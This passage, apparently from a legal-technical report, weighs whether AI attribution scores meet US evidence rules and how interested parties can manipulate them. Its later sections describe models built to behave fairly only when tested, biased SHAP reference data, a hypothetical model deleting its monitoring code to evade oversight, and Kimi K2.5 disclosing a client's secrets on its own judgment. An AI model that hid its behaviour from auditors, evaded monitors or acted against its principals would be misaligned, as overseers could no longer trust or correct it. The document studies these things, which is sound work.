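A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed on one measure. For this measure, Eftekharizadeh replaced the direction's value with the one it would have had under a different cue, rather than erasing the direction. The shift was only 0.00047, but it exceeded both the scrambled and random controls every time. However, the real edit was nearly three times as large as the scrambled one and about twelve times as large as the random one, which might explain the larger shift. Eftekharizadeh reports both the pass and this problem, and did not change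 the rule afterwards.

A failed control here means only that the experiment has not shown that the explanation uses the cue. The cue could still act through a part of the model that nobody edited, or through several parts together. For the same reason, an investigator who finds no effect from one internal edit cannot rule out the suspected cause.

The control an intervention needs depends on what the investigator changes. Replacing the courier's postcode needs no control, because it changes only what she asked about. Deleting a sentence from a prompt also shortens the prompt, so it is better to replace the sentence with a neutral one of the same length. If an expert suppresses a latent and the harmful answers stop, the court should ask whether they also stopped when the expert made an equally large edit unrelated to the suspected cause.

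## Whether attribution meets the reliability tests for expert and forensic evidence

Suppose the courier sues the bank in a US federal court with only her list of scores to explain the model's 14%. Her expert wants to tell the jury that her postcode got +5 and that the bank would have lent her the money if she had lived somewhere average. The judge must first admit this testimony, and the same score can meet one rule of evidence but not another.

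### From relevance to a verdict

Under Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio only has to differ from 1. The bank would probably fail if it cited the impossibility theorem to argue that no reading of the scores guarantees such a ratio, because the theorem covers whole classes of models and the judge is asking about one score from one model.

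Rule 702, on expert witnesses, is much harder to satisfy. The party calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable principles and methods, and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. Rule 403 also lets the judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury, confusing the issues or wasting time substantially outweighs its value.

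Federal judges have confused the two standards of proof. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) proposes amending Rule 104 to spell them out. For relevance, the judge would ask only whether a jury could reasonably find that the evidence makes a fact more or less probable. For most other admissibility questions, the judge would have to find that the necessary facts are more likely than not true.

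If the judge admits the opinion, the jury decides how much weight to give it, and the bank's lawyer will presumably show them the rerun that returned 11%. Even when the expert's testimony was properly admitted, the judge can still end the case for insufficient evidence by ruling that no reasonable jury could find for the courier.

| Opinion based on the +5 | Relevant? | Admissible under Rule 702? | Sufficient on that point? |
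|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's model uses postcodes | Yes | Yes, if the expert shows that the software computed the score correctly | Yes |
| Her postcode raised her own estimate | Yes | Doubtful without a test | Probably not |
| The bank would have lent to her at an average postcode | Probably | Unlikely | No |

So the courier's lawyer should ask the expert for the first opinion and get a rerun for the other two.

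### SHAP and the Daubert factors

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the US Supreme Court said that a judge deciding whether a method is reliable can consider whether it can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. The court said that these factors were not a checklist, and in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) it extended the approach from scientists to all expert witnesses. Judges can also consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, whose fourth edition, published at the end of 2025, added a guide to AI.

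Whether an attribution method meets the reliability tests depends on what the expert uses it for. For example, an expert might use SHAP to support the opinion that the top-ranked input decided a refusal.

Anyone with the model can easily test this opinion by changing the input and rerunning the application. Mothilal and colleagues ran roughly this test, and their results suggest that an expert who always blamed the top-ranked input would have a very high error rate on one dataset and probably a much lower one on another. SHAP's error rate therefore depends on the kind of model, and the expert has to show which kind the bank uses.

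Specialists have reviewed SHAP at length, but many of their publications are objections to it. These include the proof that SHAP can be no better than guessing and the examples in which it gives a decisive input a score of zero. A judge who only counted publications would therefore overestimate how much peer review supports SHAP.

Attribution is weak on the standards test because US credit rules accept more than one comparison group. Two careful experts could follow every existing rule and name different causes for the same refusal. On general acceptance, data scientists widely use SHAP to inspect models, but the expert wants to use it for a different purpose, to prove what decided a refusal.

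DNA software has a stronger testing record. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), police had found DNA from three people on a gun. A program called STRmix estimated that the mixture was 49 million times more likely if the defendant had contributed to it than if he had not. The trial judge excluded the result, but an appeals court reversed that decision. Researchers had tested the program on mixtures with known contributors. When they compared such mixtures with the DNA of 300,000 non-contributors, the program's results wrongly supported inclusion about 1% of the time.

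Like an attribution method, STRmix computes a score for one case, and few jurors could check the arithmetic. But laboratories have measured how often STRmix's score is wrong, which required mixing DNA by hand. A bank would only need to rerun old applications to get a comparable figure for attribution, so the lack of one is hard to excuse.

### The gap between a score and an opinion

Even if an expert's method is reliable, a judge can exclude a conclusion that goes beyond what the method supports. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician who had worked with fluids contaminated by PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals, blamed the PCBs for his lung cancer. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice were injected with massive doses and developed a different type of tumour. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts' opinions. It said a judge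 may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered" and need not accept a link that rests only on the expert's word.

Some evidence about language models has the same weakness as the mouse studies, which used large doses in a different animal. Che and Li got a clear effect only by pushing a latent beyond its normal range, and OpenAI's figures for the "provocative" latent come from a different model from the one that misbehaved. An expert who used results like these to conclude that a particular latent caused a particular answer would be making a similar extrapolation.

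In the courier's case, the expert has a score for her estimate but needs to support a claim about the refusal. Computing the score more precisely would not help, so the expert can either run the application again or offer a narrower opinion.

Rather than exclude the expert altogether, a judge may allow testimony that the model used the postcode but forbid testimony about what the bank would otherwise have done. That seems the most likely outcome for a competent attribution report, though the bank's lawyer may argue that the remaining testimony hardly helps the jury.

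### Valid in general and valid in this case

In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed forensic methods such as fingerprint and bite-mark comparison, and distinguished two kinds of validity. A method has foundational validity if studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with a measured error rate. It has validity as applied if the examiner can use it competently, did so in the case at hand, and reports no more certainty than the studies support. PCAST linked the first to Rule 702's requirement that methods be reliable and the second to its requirement that they be applied reliably.

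For methods that depend on human judgement, PCAST wanted "black-box" studies, in which researchers count the mistakes examiners make when comparing samples without knowing the answers. It found that fingerprint comparison passes, but with a higher rate of false matches than jurors probably expect. The rate could have been as high as 1 in 306 in a study for the FBI, and 1 in 18 in a study by a Florida police laboratory. PCAST also found that bite-mark comparison failed. The Justice Department rejected the report's recommendations, and many judges continued to admit methods it had criticised.

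The phrase "as high as" matters. If a method's true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 / n

so a perfect record over 30 trials is compatible with an error rate of about 10%, and it takes 300 flawless trials to bring the upper limit down to 1%. An expert who says that a method "has never been wrong" should expect to be asked how many times anyone checked.

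#### A blind study of attribution

Researchers could run a study of this kind on loan models without inventing much. They would collect several models of the types lenders use and a few thousand refused applications. For each application, they would choose a replacement value for every input in advance, rerun the model with one replacement at a time, and record which changes reversed the refusal. They would keep these results sealed as the ground truth.

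Examiners would then receive each application with its attribution scores, but without the model, and mark each input "decisive", "not decisive" or "cannot tell". Many of the applications should have no decisive input, like that of the earlier applicant who would still have been refused if any one of her three risk factors had been removed. If every application had a decisive input, an examiner could look skilled by always naming the input with the highest score. The researchers would also have to publish the "cannot tell" answers, since an examiner could avoid almost any error by giving that answer in hard cases.

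The result would be a sensitivity and a false-positive rate for each type of model. Even good figures need care when the expert has searched through many candidates. Suppose an application has twenty inputs, exactly one of which is decisive, and the method flags 80% of decisive inputs and 5% of the rest. The expected number of correct flags is 0.8, and the expected number of false ones is

19 × 0.05 = 0.95

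Any one flagged input therefore has about a 46% chance of being decisive, just short of the civil standard of proof, which requires more than 50%. With a hundred candidates, as in a short list of latents, false flags would outnumber correct ones by about six to one.

Anthropic's CHIVE test comes close to this design, because its predictors judged the effects of edits without seeing the results. But its scores are not error rates, since a false-positive rate can't be calculated until somebody decides how confident a predictor must be to answer "yes". Mistakes would presumably also be more common in casework, because an investigator can't discard the edits with middling effects.

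Even a successful study would leave validity as applied unsettled. The expert in the courier's case would have to show that the bank's model resembles the ones in the study, that the software version and baseline were the same, and that the expert had passed a similar blind test. The failure of gradient estimates on the robot model π0.5 showed that resemblance matters. If the bank's model still runs, the expert can easily check the method on a few hundred of the bank's own refusals and report the results. The other side will then ask why the expert didn't include the courier's application in that test.

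### Whether a score misleads more than it helps

Rule 403 requires courts to weigh what evidence proves against how far it may mislead. A list of attribution scores such as +5, +2, +2 and −1 looks like a measurement, and jurors may mistake it for a list of causes or, worse, probabilities.

Some evidence suggests that explanations can increase people's trust in an AI without improving their judgment. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results. Adding explanations, which for the reviews meant highlighting influential words, brought no further improvement but made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The participants weren't jurors, and they were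 deciding whether to rely on an answer, not what had caused it, but an attribution report would show a jury the same kind of highlighting.

Under the official note to Rule 403, judges weighing evidence may consider whether the party could prove the same point another way, and this may decide whether attribution scores are admitted. A score is worth much less when rerunning the model would answer the question directly, so the case for excluding it is strongest when the model still exists. If the bank has deleted the model and only the stored scores remain, the judge has more reason to admit them and could tell jurors that they are untested estimates.

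Judges who decide cases without a jury worry less about Rule 403, and regulators mostly aren't bound by these rules. A fair-lending examiner can read a SHAP report at the start of an inquiry and decide later how much weight to give it.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses. If a bank's lawyer gives the court a report printed by a clerk, no expert is giving an opinion, and it is unclear whether anyone has to show that the software behind the report is reliable. A committee of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules has been trying to address this. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2025) recommended publishing a new Rule 707 for comment. According to the law firm Proskauer, the Justice Department cast the only vote against.

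The text published in August 2025 covered "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Such evidence had to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if that rule would have applied to a witness stating the same conclusion. The text exempted the outputs of simple instruments such as thermometers.

By the February 2026 deadline, the committee had received 59 written comments. Only three supported the rule as drafted, while 27 wanted revisions and 27 opposed it. According to Proskauer, a group of trial lawyers objected that the rule could cover routine evidence such as location data, and others feared that only rich litigants could afford the necessary experts. In testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), one witness complained that judges would have to adapt "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" to algorithms.

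On 7 May 2026 the drafting committee decided not to go ahead with the rule for now. Members agreed to discuss a new draft, which Furman reproduces, with technical experts in the autumn. The draft replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires the party offering the evidence to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The Standing Committee, which oversees all the federal rules, met on 3 and 4 June. Proskauer says it decided to send the rule back, but the drafting committee had listed the rule only as an information item, so there was no proposal to approve.

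#### Which attribution reports it would cover

If the courier's expert runs SHAP and testifies about the results, Rule 702 applies and no version of Rule 707 does. The new rule is for output introduced by a clerk who only ran the software, or for a printout submitted with only a certificate that it is genuine. It would not apply when a printout is used for a purpose that requires no expert judgement. For example, the courier could offer the bank's refusal letter simply to show what the bank told her.

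The change of wording may exclude some attribution reports. A table of SHAP scores is plainly machine-generated, but the new draft defines AI as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions". Attribution software makes none of these and only performs a calculation on a model that does. A judge might well treat scores computed from an AI model as a product of AI, or might treat them as ordinary arithmetic. An investigating AI model's written account of an incident would fall more clearly within the draft.

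Public defenders made a similar distinction at the May meeting for Cellebrite, a tool that extracts data from phones. They argued that a straight copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but that a program's inferences about the owner's key contacts should face the same scrutiny as an expert's opinion. By that reasoning, a log of what the courier's bank fed into its model may need no expert because it is a copy, but the scores should face that scrutiny because they are inferences.

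Where the draft does apply, its explanatory note could almost serve as a list of questions for an attribution expert. It covers whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to the case, what records the system keeps, whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, whether the opponent can get access to it, and whether someone can reproduce the output. Reproducing an attribution would require the saved model, the baseline, the software version and, if the software sampled its mixtures, the random seed.

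The note also says that if nobody can explain how an AI system reached a result, the judge should usually find that the result hasn't been shown to be reliable. A party might therefore offer attribution scores as the missing explanation, but unvalidated scores would add little support for a system whose accuracy hasn't been measured either. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) suggested that validation studies showing a low error rate could make up for the lack of an explanation. The 2026 draft keeps this idea but calls for an expert to present the evidence. Output from a system with a low measured error rate could therefore be admitted without any attribution.

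#### The position this autumn

Rule 707 isn't in force, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that any version was more than three years away. The advisory committee was due to meet in Boston on 15 October, according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026). LCJ, a group that represents companies and defence lawyers, describes the event in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* as a symposium on whether the AI rules are needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

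Not everyone thinks this is a great loss. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that existing rules already make experts prove the reliability of their AI tools (abstract in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). He sees a gap only where ordinary witnesses repeat what an AI system told them, and would fill it by treating such statements as hearsay. The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from reporting what another person said, so under his proposal a loan officer could not simply testify that "the software says it was the postcode".

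For the courier it makes little difference. Her side needs an expert in any case, and Rule 702 already applies to experts.

### What courts have decided

No court appears to have published a ruling on whether a gradient or Shapley attribution is admissible to prove why an AI system produced an output. The Justice Department told the rules committee in May that the problem of AI evidence offered without an expert had not yet reached the courts, though the public defenders said they were already seeing it. The closest decisions come from state courts that apply the older *Frye* test, which requires a new method to be generally accepted in its field.

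In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), a man accused of murder wanted to show jurors a phone video that an expert had sharpened with AI software. The judge excluded it because forensic video analysts had not accepted the technique and the software used "opaque methods" to add detail that the camera hadn't recorded. The case is only partly comparable to attribution, because a saliency map adds nothing to the original evidence. But the judge asked whether the relevant specialists accepted the tool for this purpose, and did not treat its popularity elsewhere as enough.

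The decision in *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York dispute over a family trust, depended partly on repeatability. A financial expert had used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to check some calculations and couldn't remember what he had asked it. The judge put a simple investment question to Copilot on three computers and got three slightly different answers. The judge held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that the court may need to hold a hearing on its reliability. An attribution expert can make scores repeatable by saving the settings, but repeatable scores can still be inaccurate.

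### Ontario's draft rules

Draft provisions from Ontario's civil rules committee would give judges more discretion. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that a court could require anyone offering acknowledged AI evidence to identify the system, its training data, and its inputs and prompts, and to provide proof that it is valid and reliable. If a party conceals that AI produced the material, the court would presume it inadmissible. The committee has sent the rules to the province's attorney general and expected a revised text in November.

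The American draft sets four requirements that the evidence must always meet. The Canadian draft, as described, lists what a judge may ask for, so a judge might admit an unopposed attribution report after asking few questions. But it names discriminatory bias as a priority, which would help the courier, and it seems to apply whether or not an expert testifies.

It also addresses a problem that attribution shares, which is that the result depends on how the question is framed. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee, gives the example of two people who get different answers from an AI system because one asks it to compare an employee's productivity with that of colleagues and the other asks it to compare the employee's *lack* of productivity. Because prompts can reveal a lawyer's strategy, the rules would not force a party to disclose them, but a judge could refuse the evidence if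 the party withholds them. An attribution similarly depends on its baseline, so a judge would have good reason to ask what the courier's expert had compared her with.

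## Explanations produced by a party with a stake in the result

The bank's engineers and lawyers can run the same attribution software on the same refusal and want different things from it. An engineer looking for a fault gains nothing from a misleading score. But in a lawsuit, the bank benefits if the courier's postcode scores low, and it probably has the only copy of the model.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative from adversarial settings. The people giving and receiving an explanation want the same thing in a cooperative setting, such as debugging or scientific research, but have conflicting interests in an adversarial one, such as when a customer wants to contest a refused loan. They argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for its output, only many plausible ways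 of summarising the calculation, so whoever prepares the explanation can pick the summary that suits them and nobody can show that it is the wrong one.

The courier's question is narrow enough for a rerun to answer, so the claim that there is no true reason is too strong in that case. The claim does hold for her list of scores, which can change while the model stays the same.

### Several explanations of one decision

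Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain the same model's prediction of one person's income. SHAP gave age a large share of the credit, whereas a method that searches for altered inputs ranked capital gains first. A single method's results can also change with its settings. LIME's scores depend on how wide a neighbourhood it samples around the person. In a made-up dataset with two groups of people, switching SHAP's reference data from one group to everyone moved almost all the credit from one input to the other.

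A company can also influence explanations through its choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) made the same prediction for 94% of patients, but SHAP could explain a shared prediction quite differently for each model. A bank with two equally accurate models could choose the one whose explanations suit it better.

Later researchers found that even routine data preparation, such as grouping ages into bands, can change the result. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) took one person from a US census dataset and grouped ages into twelve bands before running SHAP, without changing the model. Age fell from the most important input to the fifth, and its score dropped from 0.99 to 0.37. The researchers then had a program search for the bands that would best hide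 age's importance, and at least 88% of the resulting explanations still added up to the model's original decision. An auditor who checked only whether the scores matched the decision would usually have found nothing wrong.

In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) automated the search for a convenient model. Their program looked for models that were at least as accurate as an ordinary one, but in which the ordinary model's most important input was no longer among the top three. It found one within an hour for 15 of 23 datasets, and in less than six minutes for 14 of those. In a longer search that targeted 92 inputs, it found no acceptable model for 20 of them. The method works when inputs carry overlapping information, as postcode, income and rental history probably do, because a model can then rely on one instead of another without losing accuracy.

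Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has done this. It would also be of limited use after an incident, because the model that refused the courier already exists. The bank would need to have run the search before deploying the model, or else pass off a substitute as the original.

### Models that behave differently under test

Models built to deceive the explanation method are a more serious problem. Both SHAP and LIME run models on some inputs that resemble no real person, like Sheh's six-foot one-year-old. In 2020 Slack and colleagues showed that a model can discriminate against real people but behave fairly on such artificial inputs, so that its explanations hide the discrimination. Sharma and colleagues compare this to carmakers cheating on emissions tests.

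A company can also manipulate the reference data without changing the model. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) reduced a sensitive input's SHAP score by up to 90% by biasing which people were included in the reference data, and the attack went undetected.

Some checks can catch the first kind of deception. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes AXE, a measure that scores an explanation by how well the inputs it names as important predict the model's outputs. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), which repeats Slack and colleagues' attack, AXE always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. AXE worked well against this known attack, but it may not catch new ones. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence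 (AI)* (2026), researchers have proved that a company can disguise an unfair model even when its predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations instead of inspecting the model directly.

Rerunning an edited application may also fail to expose a model built to cheat. If the edit makes the applicant implausible, the model might treat the application as a test. An investigator who suspects cheating should keep the edits realistic, compare the results with decisions about real applicants, and read the code.

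### Two honest experts

The explanations can conflict even if both experts are honest. Suppose the courier's expert uses the average applicant as the baseline, as the bank's engineer did. The bank's expert prefers a baseline closer to the courier and chooses a borrower from her district who only just passed, with an estimate of 10%. This borrower has an ordinary rental history, owes €3,000 compared with the courier's €9,000, and earns a little more than she does.

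| | Compared with the average applicant (6%) | Compared with a neighbour who just passed (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode | +5 | 0 |
| Rental history | +2 | 0 |
| Debts | +2 | +3 |
| Income | −1 | +1 |
| Total | +8 | +4 |

The courier's expert reports that her postcode was the main reason, and the bank's expert reports that it was her debts. Both did the arithmetic correctly. The postcode scores zero in the second column because the neighbour shares it.

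Neither main reason explains the refusal by itself. Her estimate would have been 11% with either an average postcode or debts of only €3,000. With both changes, it would have been 8%, and she would have got the loan.

The bank's expert may have had good reasons for choosing the neighbour as the baseline, or may have tried ten baselines and kept the one that made the postcode seem irrelevant. The table would look the same in either case, so selective choice is harder to deal with than outright deception, which at least involves a rigged model or a skewed sample that someone could find.

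### Interventions can be cherry-picked too

Supporters of attribution can reply that a party with a stake in the result can also choose which interventions to report. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a lender who tells a woman that the model would have accepted her if she had earned more and worked two more years. This is true, but the model would also have accepted her if she had been a man, which the lender doesn't mention.

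Under one definition, an explanation is cherry-picked if another one ranks higher by the provider's own criterion, such as changing as few inputs as possible. But a provider can look at the candidate explanations first and choose which criterion to announce afterwards. In one test, the provider claimed to prefer the fewest changes while secretly avoiding any change to sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor found no discrepancies after checking ten cases and eight after checking a hundred.

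Manipulation is even harder to detect because the software searches partly at random. Hinns and colleagues paired 100 ordinary runs with 100 in which the software could not change sensitive inputs. In 25 of the pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, so the manipulated explanations looked better than the ordinary ones.

This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks counterfactual evidence is neutral, but it has less force when the court has already named the suspected cause. The software in the study could search for any change that would reverse a decision, whereas the courier has asked about her postcode. The bank's main remaining choice is which postcode to substitute for hers. It could report the result for the average postcode and leave out the result for one from its safest district. Her expert could then run the safest postcode, which would give the court two true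 facts about the model, but no further run could settle which of the two baselines in the table is right.

### Fixing the settings in advance

One remedy is to make people choose their methods before they see the results. Hinns and colleagues want industries such as banking to agree on standard methods and criteria, with random seeds set by policy. Sharma and colleagues suggest registering the analysis plan beforehand, as many medical researchers do. In the courier's case, the two experts could agree on the comparison group, the replacement values and the software version before either works with the model.

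Cryptography can enforce part of this. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the bank first publishes a commitment, a string of characters that ties it to one set of model weights without revealing them. The bank can commit to its explanation settings in the same way. Each explanation then comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the customer confirm that the bank computed it from the committed model, without seeing the weights. For neural networks, producing a proof took at most a minute and a half, and checking it took 0.12 seconds.

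This would stop a bank from refusing people with one model and explaining the refusals with another. But Yadav and colleagues tested it only on versions of LIME, and proving that the bank followed its settings doesn't show that they were sensible. The bank could try fifty settings on last year's applications and commit to the one that makes it look best. Agreement between opposing experts is cruder but handles that problem better, because the other side has a say in choosing the settings.

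### Disclosing every run

If nobody fixed the settings in advance, the next best thing is to know what else the expert tried. The code alone doesn't show this. Hinns and colleagues point out that an auditor who reproduces an explanation confirms that the stated procedure leads to it, but can't tell whether the provider ran other procedures without disclosing them.

Rule 26 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an expert hired to testify to disclose the facts or data considered in forming the opinion. But the other side ordinarily can't question a consultant who was hired for the case and won't testify. The bank's lawyers could have a consultant try thirty baselines and then suggest the one that best suits the bank to the testifying expert. To prevent this, a judge would have to order the parties to log every run of the model made for the case, including those by consultants,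 and the lawyers would surely object.

The opposing expert can partly make up for missing disclosure by running a range of reasonable analyses. Sharma and colleagues propose plotting the results as a histogram and looking at where the reported one falls. If the courier's postcode scored between +3 and +6 against most comparison groups and zero only against people from her own district, the judge would have good reason to ask why the bank's expert chose that district. An extreme result doesn't prove bad faith, though. The courier's expert would also need access to the bank's model to produce the histogram.

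### Getting access to the model

Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the company's explanations and test the decisions directly. That seems right about the company's explanations, but the argument may undervalue attribution as a guide to what to test. *XAudit* (2022) found in its experiments that explanations substantially reduced the number of queries an audit needed. However, the paper left incorrect explanations to future work, and those are the main worry when the company supplies them. An examiner with access to the model can compute attribution scores independently.

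Without such access, customers could pool their decisions and explanations and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) proves that this can take a very large number of queries, especially when the model has many inputs.

Companies often resist giving access, using arguments that Cen, Ismael and Zheng describe in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*. Some of these arguments challenge the request itself, for example by claiming that a general description of the system is enough or that a human made the real decision. Others are about the burden of complying, such as exposing trade secrets or users' private information, or producing a large volume of data. Together, these arguments can block a claimant, who can't justify the request without evidence that only the company has.

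Courts reached opposite decisions in two criminal cases about access to the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court refused the defendant access, partly because published studies had already validated the program. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court noted that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies, and granted access. The defence also strengthened its case by citing a similar program, in which a code review had found an undocumented step that could overstate the evidence of guilt. The courier's lawyer should therefore ask who conducted any validation study that the bank relies on.

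Formal access can also be less useful than it sounds. In *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI provided two virtual machines on which the newspapers' lawyers could search its training data. After the lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching, the programs and results on one machine were lost. The *Times* blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed the way the newspapers had used the machine.

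Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test for judges. A request goes forward only if the claimant can't prove the claim now but could with the company's level of access. The judge then compares benefit and risk:

benefit of requested access / risk of requested access ≥ benefit of minimum access / risk of minimum access

"Minimum access" is the least access that would let the claimant reproduce the event behind the claim. The benefit is what the claimant would have to pay to get equivalent access another way, and the risk is the company's expected financial loss. The company may offer a safer alternative if it serves the same purpose.

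If the courier asks only for supervised reruns of her own application, that is roughly the minimum, so the two sides are equal and she passes. If she also demands the model's weights, the bank's risk may rise faster than her benefit. The test's weakness is that someone has to put figures on these risks and benefits, and the bank is the main source for its own risk. Still, the test focuses on what the claimant needs to find out, which for the courier is much less than the whole model.

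A company might still refuse. Cen and colleagues would let it accept an adverse inference instead, meaning the fact-finder may assume that the missing evidence would have hurt the company's case. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, the court would have to presume the product was defective.

### Experts appointed by the court

A judge can also take the choice of expert away from the parties. Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a US federal judge can appoint an expert. Both sides may question the expert, and in most civil cases they must pay the expert's fees. American judges rarely use this power, partly because they are used to leaving the evidence to the parties. English judges can direct the parties to use a single joint expert.

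A neutral expert has no reason to prefer the neighbour to the average applicant as a baseline, but must still choose one and might choose badly. If the expert reports only attribution scores, the choice of baseline will be unbiased, but the scores still won't address the question the court needs answered. The court would do better to have the expert rerun the application with replacement values that both sides have seen in advance.

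The expert may be hard to find. Cen and colleagues note that few people know enough about AI systems, and that many of those who do have conflicts of interest. But an appointed expert can answer the bank's objection about trade secrets by running the courier's application on the bank's own computers and telling her side only the results.

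## What rerunning a system after an incident can and cannot show

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. xAI paused Grok's replies that evening and later that week published an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. Engineers had looked for the cause through "multiple ablations and experiments", meaning they removed parts of Grok's instructions and checked whether the replies changed. So within days of an incident, a developer had run the kind of test that critics of attribution scores ask for.

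### What xAI published about Grok

According to xAI, an update on the evening of 7 July brought back outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Its engineers blamed three lines that told Grok to speak bluntly without fear of offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to echo whatever views were already in a thread, including hate speech. It removed the outdated code and published Grok's new standing instructions on GitHub.

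Outsiders couldn't check this conclusion. xAI didn't report how many replies the engineers had generated, which threads they had used, or how often the replies were hateful before and after each deletion. It also didn't say whether one of the lines would have been enough or all three were necessary, which is the difference between the either-input and both-inputs models. Testing this takes eight versions of the instructions, because each line can be present or absent. At a hundred replies per version, that is 800 replies, which would cost a company like xAI almost nothing. A table showing how often each version produced hateful replies would have been far more useful to outsiders than the new instructions.

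Someone with access to a Grok model could add the three lines to its instructions and see what happens. But a fair test would also need the same version of the model, the rest of the old instructions and the code that fed Grok other people's posts.

The experiments were probably good enough for xAI's purpose, which was to stop the posts. A court would have more questions, because the outdated lines and the update that restored them may both be but-for causes, and different people may have been responsible for each. Rerunning the system cannot show who approved the update or why nobody caught the problem beforehand.

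### Reading the reasoning, then editing the prompt

Researchers have since begun to publish investigations of this kind, with the rates included, under the name "model forensics". *If we had a misalignment warning shot* explains why the cause matters, using the example of a model that deletes the code its developer uses to monitor it. If the model was confused, perhaps only trying to make a program faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive actions until a user approves them should be enough. If it was deliberately avoiding oversight, it would get around the filter, and the company would need something more expensive.

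Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) investigated several such cases by first reading the model's chain of thought, the text it writes before acting, for possible explanations. They then edited the prompt or the files so that the explanations predicted different behaviour, and ran the model many times. *Model Incrimination*, a related conference paper, describes the same procedure and warns that the chain of thought does not always reflect what drives the model. Supporters of the middle view propose using attribution scores in the same way, to suggest explanations that reruns can then test.

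In the most detailed case, the researchers asked Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, to improve an email seeking investment for a company in Myanmar. One of the company's files showed that its biggest client was a government agency that used its product to track an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model told the investors about this, which the study calls whistleblowing. The model never did so when the researchers replaced the incriminating content with something harmless.

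The model's reasoning mentioned human rights, the law, the investors' interests, and the fact that nobody regularly checked the logs. The researchers edited each of these and a few other things.

| Change to the files or prompt | Whistleblowing |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Ethical content removed (the company tracks vehicles instead of people) | 35% |
| Sentence about an unsupervised workflow removed | 51% |
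| File states that investors face no risk | 54% |
| File states that the operations are lawful | 56% |
| Company based in Sweden instead of Myanmar | 59% |
| Model told that disclosure would badly damage the company | 64% |
| Several factors removed together | about 3% |

Removing the ethical content reduced whistleblowing the most, but more than half of the whistleblowing remained. Counting only the reasons the model gave would have produced a different ranking. When it had to justify its changes to the email, the model cited investors and the law in nearly every whistleblowing run and ethics in only 84%. It did put human rights first when the researchers made it rank its motives.

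Ethics was not the whole explanation either. With the same files, the model disclosed the surveillance in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% of those to a reporter and 11% of those to its landlords. Singh and colleagues infer that the model was mainly protecting recipients with money at stake. That is a plausible interpretation of the pattern, but the edits directly show only which facts changed the behaviour.

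### From rates to a legal probability

Suppose the investors withdraw after one of these emails, and a court has to decide whether the ethical content of the file caused the disclosure. The doubled-risk rule that US courts use for drugs and chemicals gives

(65 − 35) / 65 = 46%

which is just short of "more likely than not". For the factors that the researchers removed together, it gives

(65 − 3) / 65 = 95%

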